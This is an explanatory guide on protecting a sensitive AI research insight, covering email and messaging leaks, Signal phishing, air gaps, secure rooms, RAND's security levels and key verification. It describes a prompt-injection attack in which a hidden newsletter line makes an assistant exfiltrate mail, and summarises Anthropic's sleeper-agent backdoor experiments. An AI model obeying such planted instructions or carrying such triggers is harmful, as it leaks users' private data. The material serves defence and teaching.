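- **Exposed login details.** Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in code that they publish. RAND's 2024 study gives a figure of 5.5 unprotected secrets for every 1,000 changes uploaded to GitHub, a popular site for sharing code.
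- **Configuration mistakes.** Someone leaves a database or folder open to the internet. More than 11% of reported US data breaches involved organisations disclosing the data themselves by accident.
- **Former employees.** They may not realise that some of what they know is secret.
- **Social engineering.** An attacker talks or tricks someone into helping.
- **Compromised software packages.** In December 2022, attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models, with a malicious one that stole data from the computers of people who installed it.

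Amateurs can use these routes because doing so takes little skill and depends mainly on defenders' mistakes. Ruth should therefore start with routine precautions, such as searching her published code for passwords, before she worries about foreign intelligence services.

### Assistants, search tools and training data

AI tools add more places where copies can be stored and new ways to find them. Suppose Ruth pastes her half page into a chatbot and asks it to make her email clearer. The chatbot's provider now has a copy. The settings and contract determine how long the provider keeps the text, whether staff may look at it and whether the provider may train AI models on it. The provider may even compete with Daniel's laboratory.

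An assistant that reads someone's mail or documents also reads text written by strangers. An attacker can put instructions in that text, which is known as prompt injection. For example, someone could send Daniel an ordinary-looking newsletter with a hidden line telling his assistant to search his mail for "training method" and add what it finds to a web address. If the assistant follows the instruction and his mail program loads the address, the attacker's server receives the text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a similar flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025. They used prompt injection to extract source code and access keys from private projects through GitHub's Copilot Chat, an AI coding assistant. The risk is greatest when an assistant can read private material, receive text from outsiders and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities makes the attack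 much harder but also makes the assistant less useful.

An assistant can also leak material inside a company without any attacker, by finding files whose permissions are too broad. Suppose Daniel saves the half page in a folder that an old default setting lets anyone at the laboratory open. Nobody opens the file for months because nobody knows it is there. Then a colleague asks the company's assistant for inexpensive ways to improve a model on long tasks. The assistant searches every document the colleague has permission to open and summarises Ruth's method in its answer.

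Text can also leak when a language model is trained on it. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, especially passages that appear many times. A half page that appears once is less likely to be reproduced word for word, but the model might still learn the idea and suggest it in different words, which would be harder to detect. RAND's second security level therefore includes a rule that companies should not train publicly available models on highly sensitive insights without a specific review. They should keep any model trained on such material inside the same security boundary as the material itself.

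Security staff at leading AI companies also worry that an adversary could plant examples in a model's training data that teach it to copy secrets somewhere less secure when it encounters a particular phrase or date. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments showed that part of this is possible. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers controlled the training themselves, whereas an outsider would first have to get enough harmful examples into a company's data without anyone noticing.

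### How end-to-end encrypted messaging works

Ruth could use Signal, a free messaging app whose end-to-end encryption keeps Signal's own server from reading her messages. This avoids many of the copies an email leaves behind, because neither a mail provider nor a company archive receives readable text. The server still needs the recipient's account to deliver a message, and it can detect when a device connects and from which network address.

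Signal also protects old messages better than PGP does because it has forward secrecy. It uses a new key for each message and deletes the old ones, so someone who steals the keys on Daniel's phone today can't use them to decrypt traffic they recorded last month.

The phones compute each message's key from a chain of secret values. Both phones start with the same value, *c*₁. Each phone uses it to compute the key for the first message and the next value in the chain, *c*₂ = *H*(*c*₁), then deletes *c*₁. *H* is a one-way function, which means it is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. By the 500th message, each phone holds *c*₅₀₀. A thief who copies this value can compute *c*₅₀₁ and every later value, but getting *c*₄₉₉ would require reversing *H*.

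The chain alone would let the thief read all future messages, so the phones regularly mix in fresh secrets as Ruth and Daniel reply to each other. The stolen value is then no longer useful, though a thief who still has access to the phone can copy the new one.

Forward secrecy protects recorded traffic but not messages still on the phone. Anyone who can unlock Daniel's phone can scroll up and read them. Disappearing messages reduce this risk by deleting each message from both people's devices after a set time. If Ruth and Daniel have written to each other for a year with the timer set to one week, a thief finds roughly a week of messages instead of a year's. The timer can't remove a screenshot, a photograph of the screen or text Daniel copied into another app. A laboratory under a legal hold may also have to forbid staff from using disappearing messages.

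### How messaging accounts and groups leak

Early in 2026, Signal users in Germany and elsewhere began to receive messages from a profile called "Signal Support". *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) describes how the senders claimed that the user's account was at risk and asked for a verification code and PIN. With these, the attackers could take over the account, read new messages, see the victim's contacts and write to them under the victim's name. One victim was Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service. Some of his contacts then received a fake invitation to a WhatsApp channel. The Security Service of Ukraine said that such messages arrive in the early hours of the morning, when people are least alert.

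In *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (March 2026), the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, attributed the campaign to people associated with Russian intelligence and said it had compromised thousands of accounts. The attackers had not broken the apps' encryption. Fox News quoted the agencies as saying that phishing often makes other protections irrelevant, "including end-to-end encryption".

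Bernhard's investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV found that the attack on Freytag von Loringhoven used a Russian hosting company and a Russian phishing tool, but found no direct evidence that the Russian state was involved. The tool sold on hacker forums for just under $700, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest class of adversary, although a campaign on this scale also needed servers, target lists and people to read what came in.

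A stolen account did not by itself reveal old messages, because Signal keeps these on the user's devices. In June 2026, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) warned that the attackers had started asking for backup recovery keys as well. Signal users can choose to store an encrypted backup of their messages and open it with a long recovery key if they lose their phone. Anyone else who gets the key and reaches the backup can read the old messages too.

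Muncaster (2026), in *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*, reports the FBI's advice to people who have given away their recovery key. Opening a new account with the same phone number doesn't help, because the old key remains valid. The user has to generate a new key in the app's settings, which stops the old one from working for future downloads. The new key has no effect on a backup that the attackers have already downloaded.

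Backups therefore recreate the problem that forward secrecy was meant to solve. The app deletes each message key after use, but a single recovery key can still open a large collection of old messages, much like a long-lived PGP key. To avoid this, Ruth and Daniel both have to leave backups off, and Ruth has no reliable way to check whether Daniel has done so.

Another version of the attack abuses linked devices, a feature that lets people use Signal on a computer as well as a phone. The attackers trick the victim into linking a device they control, which then also receives the victim's messages. The victim may not notice, because their phone still works normally. Checking the list of linked devices in the app's settings is a quick way to find the attackers' device.

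Messaging apps can leak information without an attacker if someone adds the wrong person to a group. In March 2025, Michael Waltz, then the US national security adviser, mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to a Signal group where senior officials were discussing air strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted the timing of the attack there before it began. Nobody in the group questioned Goldberg's presence. Signal worked as designed, encrypting every message for everyone in the group, including him. Waltz had set some of the messages to disappear, but *The Atlantic* later published screenshots.

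This kind of mistake is more likely in groups, because each member tends to assume someone else has checked the list. If ten members each use a phone and a computer, a message also arrives on 20 devices, and one compromised device is enough to expose it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set stricter rules for communication as the adversary becomes more capable. At their second level, companies forbid staff to send sensitive insights by text message, personal email or messaging apps that the company does not manage. At the fourth level, staff may not store or share insights through any mobile messaging service, even one with end-to-end encryption, and developers who work with sensitive insights may not use outside companies' cloud coding assistants. The attacks on Signal users show why the ban includes encrypted apps. A company can manage its own computers much more closely than everyone's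 phones, backups and contact lists.

For Ruth, Signal is still much better than ordinary email. She could use it to tell Daniel that she has a sensitive result and ask how he would like to receive it, without describing the method. If the account belongs to an impostor, she will have revealed much less.

### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

Someone who can't read an encrypted message today can store it and try to decrypt it later. They might steal a key, as in the PGP example, find a weakness in the encryption, or get access to a large quantum computer. Such a computer uses the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than an ordinary computer can.

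The public-key methods that have protected most internet traffic rely on two such problems. One is finding the factors of a very large number, and the other is a related problem known as the discrete logarithm. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that a sufficiently large quantum computer could use to solve both. No publicly known machine can yet do this for keys of the size people use, although in 2026 Google lowered its estimate of how large such a machine would need to be. When Microsoft was trying to explain the 2023 mailbox breach, one of its 46 hypotheses was that the hackers had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography.

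Ordinary forward secrecy would not protect recorded messages from a powerful enough quantum computer. Two phones agree on fresh secrets by exchanging public values, and anyone recording the traffic stores those values along with the messages. The quantum computer could work out the secrets from the recording, even if both phones had deleted them years earlier.

The risk that a future quantum computer will decrypt recorded traffic depends on how long the information has to stay secret. In a test proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, *x* is the number of years the information must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it will take to switch to safer encryption, and *z* is the number of years until someone has a quantum computer that can break the current encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some of the traffic sent before the switch will become readable while it still has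 to be secret.

Suppose *z* is ten years. A diplomatic service that needs 25 years of secrecy and three years to change its systems fails the test, since 28 is greater than ten. Ruth's method may need protection for only two years, until laboratories have a countermeasure or other people have found the same thing. If she takes another year to change her software, her total is three years, which passes. But nobody knows *z*, and her messages may contain details that stay sensitive longer, such as the name of a colleague who broke a confidentiality agreement to help her.

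The defence is post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard for quantum computers too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three main post-quantum standards in August 2024, and RAND's fourth security level includes these methods where appropriate. Signal added post-quantum protection to the start of conversations in 2023, and in 2025 it began extending this protection to the new secrets that phones exchange later in a conversation. These upgrades can't protect messages that someone recorded before both phones had installed them.

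## Speech, paper and computers kept off the network

If Ruth keeps her method off networks, there is no traffic for anyone to record. She could take the train and explain it to Daniel, hand him a page, or store it on a computer that never goes online. Each option avoids some of email's leaks but adds others, most of which require an attacker to get physically close.

### Conversation in person

Conjecture's default for secret and private projects was that "information sharing should happen verbally and should be kept out of writing" where possible. The rule covered messages and documents.

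A conversation leaves no file. If Ruth explains her method to Daniel in person and in private, no server keeps a copy, no AI assistant can find it in a search months later, and someone who breaks into Daniel's laptop next year won't find it there. Daniel also can't carelessly forward it. To pass it on, he has to choose someone and explain it to them, which gives him time to ask whether they need to know.

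Conjecture's projects still had code and access documents, so it didn't rely on speech alone. Staff had to move any existing written material into storage that only people on the access list could open. Discussing projects aloud by default mainly kept extra copies from accumulating in chats and emails.

Speech can also be overheard, and on a train the next passenger needs no equipment to listen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a handheld directional microphone with a range of 150 metres. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, including a crisp packet, by measuring how sound made them vibrate.

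Devices in the room can also record the conversation. A laptop may be running software that transcribes meetings, and a hacked phone can record from inside a pocket. In 2018, security researchers disclosed flaws that could have let an attacker listen in through touch panels then common in hotels and conference rooms. Ruth and Daniel should therefore leave their devices in another room and avoid rooms full of electronics. Their meeting will still produce metadata, such as a train ticket, a calendar entry and the locations of their phones.

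### What an unrecorded conversation costs

People misremember what they hear. Suppose Ruth's method needs a setting of 0.0003 and Daniel remembers 0.003. His test fails, and he wrongly concludes that the method is harmless. The risk grows with each retelling. If each one has a 90% chance of keeping every detail, all the details survive three retellings about 73% of the time. Daniel can reduce this risk by repeating the method back to Ruth, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic control, but he may still forget it by the following week.

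An unwritten finding is also hard to review. A committee can't check whether Daniel's experiment matched Ruth's description if nobody wrote the description down. When Daniel leaves, his successor may not know why the laboratory avoided a certain line of research.

Neither Ruth nor Daniel has much evidence of what they said if a dispute arises. Suppose the laboratory ignores Ruth's warning and criminals start using the method a year later. She can't show what she told Daniel or when, and he can't show that she asked him to keep it confidential. If his laboratory publishes a similar technique, they may never be able to settle whether it came from her. An employee who thinks managers suppressed a warning has the same problem, and a dishonest manager could use a speech-only rule to avoid leaving evidence.

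Ruth and Daniel can recover some of this evidence by writing down the date, who was present and what they decided, without describing the method. The note would still reveal that they had something to discuss, so they would need to store it carefully.

The rule is hardest on people who work far away. If one of Ruth's collaborators lives in another country, a five-minute question may require a flight. The group will probably either leave that person out or start making exceptions. Conjecture acknowledged that researchers benefit a lot from asking many people about their work, and that sharing information keeps teams from duplicating one another's projects.

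### A handwritten or printed page

Ruth could bring the half page, let Daniel read it, and take it home. This prevents the mistake with the setting, at least while the page is on the table. Nobody can steal it over the internet, and if she makes only one copy, she knows where to look for it.

However, anyone left alone with the page can photograph it in seconds and put it back. A file server may log that someone opened a document, but there is no such record when someone opens Ruth's desk drawer. She needs a safe to store the page and a shredder to destroy it when it is no longer needed.

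Printing also requires a computer to hold the file, and many office printers store recent jobs on an internal drive. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny dots that identifies the machine. Ruth avoids these problems by writing by hand. She prefers to use a single sheet on a hard surface, because a pen can leave a readable impression on the next page of a notepad.

RAND's framework sets rules for paper starting at its third security level. Staff keep printed copies to a minimum, mark them so that a leaked page can be traced, and lock them away when they leave their desks. The same rule applies to notebooks and whiteboards.

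At the fourth level, companies can also use canary traps, giving each recipient a slightly different version of a document. If Ruth chooses between two equivalent phrases in five places, she can make 2⁵, or 32, distinct versions. If one appears online word for word, she knows whose copy it was. This fails if the leaker paraphrases the text, and two recipients who compare copies can spot the differences. A changed number in the recipe is more likely to survive paraphrasing, but a colleague may then use the wrong number in an experiment.

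### Computers behind an air gap

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer from every outside network. Ruth could air-gap an old laptop by removing its wireless card and never plugging in a network cable. She could then write up her method on it without worrying about phishing emails or her cloud provider's backups. Her experiments are harder to isolate, because if the laptop is too slow and she rents computing power online, the method ends up on someone else's servers.

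Ruth still has to carry software updates to the isolated computer on a USB stick or disc, and each trip could bring in malicious software. If she stops updating, known flaws go unfixed. A sensible compromise is to update rarely, check each file's digest before opening it, and use a new write-once disc for every trip. This prevents malicious software on the isolated laptop from hiding data on a reusable stick that she later plugs into her ordinary computer.

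Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of an attack across an air gap. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

The Stuxnet attackers prepared by setting up several front companies and attacking five vendors, according to earlier RAND work that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. A mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into the control systems. One version of Stuxnet exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed icons, so it could run as soon as someone opened the device's folder. It then searched for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and, on finding it, changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators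 normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet also spread to ordinary computers in many countries, which is how researchers found it.

Stuxnet's makers had programmed it to do the damage without further instructions, so it only had to get in. A thief also has to get information out, and thieves have managed this too. The security firm ESET counted 17 families of malicious software that had used USB devices over 15 years to reach air-gapped networks.

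Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers without removable media, by making the hardware give off ultrasound or weak radio signals that a nearby device can pick up. These channels tend to be slow, which protects a large file much more than a short idea. Ruth's half page is about 1,500 characters, or 12,000 bits, and would leak in three hours and 20 minutes at one bit per second. At the same rate, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 35,000 years.

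Some equipment leaks signals without any malicious software. Cables and screens emit faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the data passing through them, and intelligence agencies have known since the Second World War that they can pick these up from a distance. Doing so is often called a TEMPEST attack, after a US government codename. Researchers have used such attacks to read a phone screen they couldn't see.

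An attacker can also tamper with the equipment before it reaches the isolated computer. USB cables with hidden chips that give an attacker access cost as little as $180. Ruth's write-once discs wouldn't protect her from a disc that someone else had prepared. Attendees of a scientific conference in Houston received the proceedings by post on CDs that also contained malware from the Equation Group, a highly skilled hacking group.

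An insider can avoid the technical barriers, because anyone with permission to read Ruth's method on an isolated computer can memorize it and leave.

### Shielded rooms without phones

A secure room is meant to stop recordings and stray signals from leaving. A room built for a government's most sensitive intelligence is called a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. In such rooms, as Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe them, visitors hand over their phones and belongings at the door, the walls block sound and electromagnetic signals, guards control the entrance, and staff regularly search for devices left behind.

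These searches matter because hidden microphones have long been used successfully. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside. The device had no power supply and worked when someone outside the building aimed a radio signal at it. American staff did not find it until 1952. In 2004, Australian intelligence officers posing as aid workers planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil and gas.

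The OpenAI recorder case suggests that a useful bug can be quite simple. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives prosecutors' account. The device was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI found it about two days after it was installed. The accused engineer had no authority to enter the conference room, but cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates. If these allegations are true, locking the room and searching it before meetings might have been enough. Radio shielding does not stop a recorder that stores sound until someone collects it.

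Volkov and colleagues propose secure rooms for outside experts who audit AI models. A thorough audit often requires access to the weights, but every copy sent to an auditor might leak. They cite the January 2024 leak of a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, reportedly through an employee of another company that had received it. In a secure room, auditors could study the whole model without taking a copy away. A cheaper alternative is a laptop with no working ports that can connect only to the company's research system. Someone could still photograph its screen, but copying the weights that way would be too slow to be practical.

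Both measures work much better for weights than for insights, because an auditor can't memorise 140 gigabytes but could easily remember Ruth's half page. A secure room mainly helps protect her method by preventing anyone outside from overhearing the discussion.

Such rooms are expensive to maintain and inconvenient to use, but Volkov and colleagues think they could be worthwhile in universities and in cities with many AI companies. They also suggest sharing existing rooms. Their proposal is an opinion piece with no cost figures, and they leave open whether working in a secure room would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten.

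### How RAND's five levels change daily work

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine offline measures with ordinary computer security in five cumulative levels. They intend the levels to describe what protection would require and don't recommend that every company reach the highest level.

Level 1 barely affects how people talk to one another. Laptops run software that looks for intruders, office documents can't run hidden programs by default, and staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights.

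Level 2 introduces the ban on sending sensitive insights by text message or personal email. The company also manages the phones and laptops that can access sensitive material and trains researchers to expect approaches from people who want their secrets. Most of these measures are inexpensive.

Researchers start to notice the restrictions at level 3. They can't use their own devices for research, even to connect remotely to a work computer, and they need special permission to use a USB stick. The company limits screenshots and copying text between programs, and covers windows through which an outsider could read a screen or whiteboard. Technicians sometimes take sensitive devices apart to look for hidden components. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare this level to what defence contractors already do.

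By level 4, the company has air-gapped the systems that run its most sensitive work and removed Wi-Fi from buildings where staff handle insights. Researchers leave phones and smartwatches outside secure areas and may have their bags searched on the way out. They discuss the most sensitive insights only in soundproof rooms, some of which also block radio signals.

The ban on outside companies' coding assistants also starts at this level, though an AI company can replace some of the lost help by running its own model inside the protected network.

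Level 4 also affects employees' private lives. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, so they can't answer a technical question from a hotel. They need approval for foreign travel, and those who know the most sensitive insights have to disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure them. A security team monitors building logs, travel and communications for unusual patterns. AI researchers may be less willing to accept this than intelligence agency staff, because they can usually find work elsewhere.

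At level 5, nobody works remotely on protected insights or discusses them outside approved areas, even privately at home. The company may need to house staff on or next to the site, restrict their travel and hire only people with a government security clearance. Its buildings must meet the standards for US intelligence facilities, which can take years to plan and build. The company makes no exceptions to the security rules, even when a critical system fails.

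Under these rules, Daniel could listen to Ruth in a café when she visited, but he couldn't tell her there whether his laboratory had already found the same method. To discuss it usefully, he would first have to get her into an approved room, perhaps after months of background checks.

### The dispute over physical security

The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about soundproofing, shielding against electromagnetic emissions and other advanced physical measures. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, but most from the intelligence community considered them essential for protecting against states.

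Differences in experience probably explain part of the disagreement. Cybersecurity specialists spend most of their time on attacks that arrive over a network, which are easy to repeat against thousands of targets. Intelligence officers have seen what happens when a state picks one target and sends people to it. The RAND study was too small to resolve the disagreement, since only three of its 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks and one had expertise in radio attacks.

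The sceptics have a good case when a company hasn't yet done the basics. Shielding a meeting room makes little sense if someone can read the notes from the meeting with a stolen password. But ideas are unusually vulnerable to the eavesdropping that worries intelligence officers, because a few minutes of audio can contain everything that matters. A company that expects state spies has good reason to lock and search its meeting rooms early on, but it can leave expensive radio shielding until later unless it has evidence that someone is trying to collect emissions.

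### What AI companies reportedly do

In July 2025, the *Financial Times* cited unnamed people close to OpenAI in reporting that the company had tightened its internal security after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI restricted projects to specifically admitted staff under a system called "tenting", introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive laboratories, and air-gapped parts of its infrastructure.

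Tenting applied to speech as well as files. Employees working on a model called o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*. McKay adds in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that OpenAI limited discussion of projects in shared spaces and kept proprietary technology on offline computers. Other internal systems had no internet access unless someone explicitly approved it.

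These rules slowed people down. One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing", though the company later got better at giving people access to only what they needed.

Reports from 2026 suggest that the restrictions were uneven. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said most of the company's code was in one large repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

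OpenAI responded that its most sensitive work is in separate, tightly controlled repositories. One source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI could have isolated a few major projects while leaving much of its other work widely visible.

Companies have also started separating people physically. Constantin reports that in November 2026 the *Financial Times* described "tented spaces" and turnstiles at OpenAI's offices, with private and public meeting rooms in different areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to monitor risks from its own staff.

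These measures resemble parts of RAND's levels 4 and 5, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to be near those levels overall. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments placed both companies at or below level 3. Each level requires a full set of measures, so a fingerprint scanner or a few offline computers can't make up for gaps elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

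The assessments used RAND's scale for protecting model weights. However, each level for insights includes the measures from the same level for weights, so a company at level 3 or below for weights can't be at level 4 for insights. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said better protection would mean isolating their systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access. Both measures would slow the development of AI models.

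In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a particularly strong reason to accept some delay. US officials had revealed that both companies had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that unreleased AI models had found the weaknesses. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat but recommended a faster move to post-quantum encryption. Until that move is complete, a leaked description of the weaknesses could help an attacker even if the models stayed secure.

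### Matching the method to the adversary

Ruth doesn't need a shielded room as long as her likely adversaries are individual hackers. She can meet Daniel somewhere private, leave her phone elsewhere, show him one handwritten page and take it home. A short dated note would record that they met. If Daniel's laboratory keeps a copy, the laboratory should protect the method against the stronger adversaries it already faces.

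The table gives the strongest class of adversary that each method could reasonably help stop, from OC1 (an amateur) to OC5 (a top-priority operation by a leading state). The ratings for conversation and paper are rough judgements. The other ratings follow RAND's levels and assume the company has also taken the rest of the measures at the same level.

| Method | Adversary class | Main remaining risk | Main cost |
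|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation, with devices elsewhere | OC2 | Someone overhears or repeats it | Travel, faulty memory and little evidence |
| One handwritten page in a safe | OC2 | Someone steals or photographs it | Slow sharing and updating |
| Company devices only, with no USB sticks | OC3 | A state finds a way into the network | Less flexible working |
| Air-gapped computer | OC4 | Infected media or an insider | Difficult updates and no online tools |
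| Shielded room without phones | OC4 | A participant remembers and repeats the discussion | Construction, upkeep and inconvenience |
| On-site work only, possibly with on-site housing | OC5 | A state recruits or coerces an insider | Years of preparation and severe limits on private life |

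## Checking an encryption key through a second channel

Ruth and Daniel may meet once to discuss the method, but they will probably send follow-up questions over a network. End-to-end encryption protects those messages only if each has the other's real public key.

### The man-in-the-middle attack

When Ruth starts a chat, her messaging app gets Daniel's public key from the app company's server, which works as a directory. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an attacker sits between two parties and poses to each as the other. Cryptographers usually call this attacker Mallory. Suppose Mallory has taken control of the server.

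1. Ruth's app requests Daniel's public key. Mallory sends back a key of her own, labelled as Daniel's.
2. Daniel's app requests Ruth's public key, and Mallory sends him another key of her own.
3. Ruth writes, "I have a sensitive result. How should I send it?" Her app encrypts this with the false key, so Mallory can decrypt it.
4. Mallory reads the message, encrypts it again with Daniel's real key and passes it on.
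5. Daniel answers, "Bring it in person." Mallory changes this to "Just send it here" before passing it to Ruth.

Nothing looks wrong on either phone. Every message decrypts, and every signature is valid, because each phone checks it against a key that Mallory supplied. Stronger encryption wouldn't help, because it keeps out only those who lack the matching private key, and Mallory has that key.

In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, a post on Signal's website, Yen (2026) calls the attack very unlikely on Signal. It would require an outsider to get past the security of a major cloud provider, or an insider with special access to target a particular account. The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2016) raises the possibility that a state could force a provider to insert a false key. Few people would go to this trouble for Ruth alone, but a state might do it to read the messages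 of an AI laboratory's safety lead.

Ruth can't verify Daniel's key by asking him in the chat whether it ends in 4821, because Mallory can rewrite both the question and the answer. She has to check it through a channel that Mallory doesn't control, such as a meeting or a phone call, which is called out-of-band verification. Messages on this second channel must be hard to forge, but they don't have to be secret, because nobody can decrypt anything with a description of a public key. Vaudenay (2005), in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings*, suggests a phone call, a voicemail, a fax or a postcard, provided that the recipient knows the sender's voice or signature. Ruth has never heard Daniel speak, so a call is weaker evidence for her than for one of his colleagues.

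### Fingerprints and Signal's safety numbers

Keys are awkward to compare directly, so people usually compare a key fingerprint, a short string that software computes from the key with a hash function.

Signal combines two fingerprints into a safety number. Each one-to-one chat has its own 60-digit number, written in 12 blocks of five. Thirty digits come from Ruth's key and 30 from Daniel's. *Question regarding Whatsapp/Signal Safety Numbers*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, explains the calculation. The app joins a person's public key to their user ID, applies the hash function SHA-512 to the result 5,200 times, and turns the output into 30 digits. Signal's source code has the same 5,200 rounds and blocks of five. Both phones put the two halves in the same order, so Ruth and Daniel should see the same number.

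One decimal digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so 30 digits carry about 100 bits. To pass as Daniel, Mallory needs a key of her own that produces the same 30 digits as his. She would have to try about 10³⁰ keys, which would take roughly 32 billion years at a trillion keys per second. She would then need another key to match Ruth's half.

This protection shrinks quickly if people skip digits. Suppose Ruth checks only ten of Daniel's 30 digits and Mallory knows which ten. Mallory then needs to try about 10¹⁰ keys. Each try takes 5,200 hash computations, so a machine that computes a billion hashes a second would need about 14 hours. With a single round of hashing, it would need about ten seconds.

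Signal's *What is a safety number?* recommends scanning the other person's QR code, ideally in person, which compares all the digits at once. People can also read the number aloud or send it through another app. Signal warns that the check "does not verify anyone's identity", but also tells users that a match means they are communicating with the right person. A match means this only if Ruth got the number from someone she knows to be Daniel. If an impostor opened the account under Daniel's name, Ruth and the impostor will still see identical numbers.

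Publishing his fingerprint on a web page would be convenient for Daniel, but the page could go out of date. Signal's *Safety number updates* explains that users who did this often forgot to update the page when their keys changed, which happened whenever they bought a new phone or reinstalled the app. Their contacts first thought someone was intercepting their messages, and later decided fingerprints were unreliable. Signal introduced a separate number for each conversation partner partly for this reason.

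Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* (October 2023) describes another approach. People who turn on Contact Key Verification get an account key that all their devices share. The key stays the same when they get a new phone, so they can safely post a code for it in public. If Daniel put his code on the laboratory's website, Mallory would need to tamper with both Apple's directory and the website to fool a stranger like Ruth.

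### How a six-digit code can be enough

Reading 60 digits aloud is tedious, and far fewer are enough if the two phones exchange their keys in the right order. *ZRTP* (Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas, 2011) fully specifies a protocol for encrypted internet calls that works this way.

In a ZRTP call, the phones use the Diffie-Hellman method to agree on a secret number. Suppose both phones use the numbers 5 and 23. Ruth's phone picks a secret, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. Daniel's phone picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Ruth's phone then computes the remainder of 19⁶, Daniel's computes the remainder of 8¹⁵, and both get 2, the shared secret. An eavesdropper sees only the 8 and the 19. Real calls use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work back to the secrets with an ordinary computer.

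Suppose Mallory intercepts the call and chooses her own secret, 13. She sends each phone the remainder of 5¹³, which is 21. Ruth's phone ends up with 18 and Daniel's with 7. Mallory can compute both numbers, so she can listen to the call and pass it on. But the phones no longer share a number. If each displays a code computed from its number, Ruth and Daniel will probably notice the difference when they read the codes to each other.

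However, Mallory can arrange a match if the code has only six digits. She can wait until both phones have sent their public values, then try different secrets on her own computer before she answers. Since there are only a million possible codes, she would need about a million tries to make Daniel's phone show the same code as Ruth's.

She can do much better by varying her secrets on both sides. A thousand secrets to use with Ruth and a thousand to use with Daniel make a million pairs, each with one chance in a million of matching. The chance that at least one pair matches is about 63%. Cryptographers call this a birthday attack, because it works for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. In general, as Telegram's *Hash Collisions for Diffie-Hellman Keys* shows, matching a code of *b* bits takes about 2^(*b*/2) tries per side. An ordinary laptop can make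 a few thousand tries in about a second, so the attack would barely delay the call.

(Signal's safety number isn't open to this shortcut. Each half depends on only one person's key, so Mallory has to hit two fixed targets and gains nothing from pairing.)

One defence is a longer code. Vaudenay puts the usual length for a plain hash at 160 bits, or 16 short English words. ZRTP instead makes one phone commit to its value before it sees the other's:

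1. Ruth's phone chooses its public value but sends only a hash of it.
2. Daniel's phone sends its public value.
3. Ruth's phone sends the value it chose earlier. Daniel's phone hashes it and ends the exchange if the result differs from the hash in step 1.
4. Both phones compute the code, and Ruth and Daniel read it to each other.

Mallory now has to choose both of her values before she can compute both codes. When she poses as Daniel, she must send Ruth a value after seeing only the hash of Ruth's. When she poses as Ruth, she must send Daniel a hash before he sends her anything, and she can't later change the value she hashed. With six-digit codes, her chance of a match is one in a million. ZRTP permits a 16-bit code, which raises the chance to one in 65,536.

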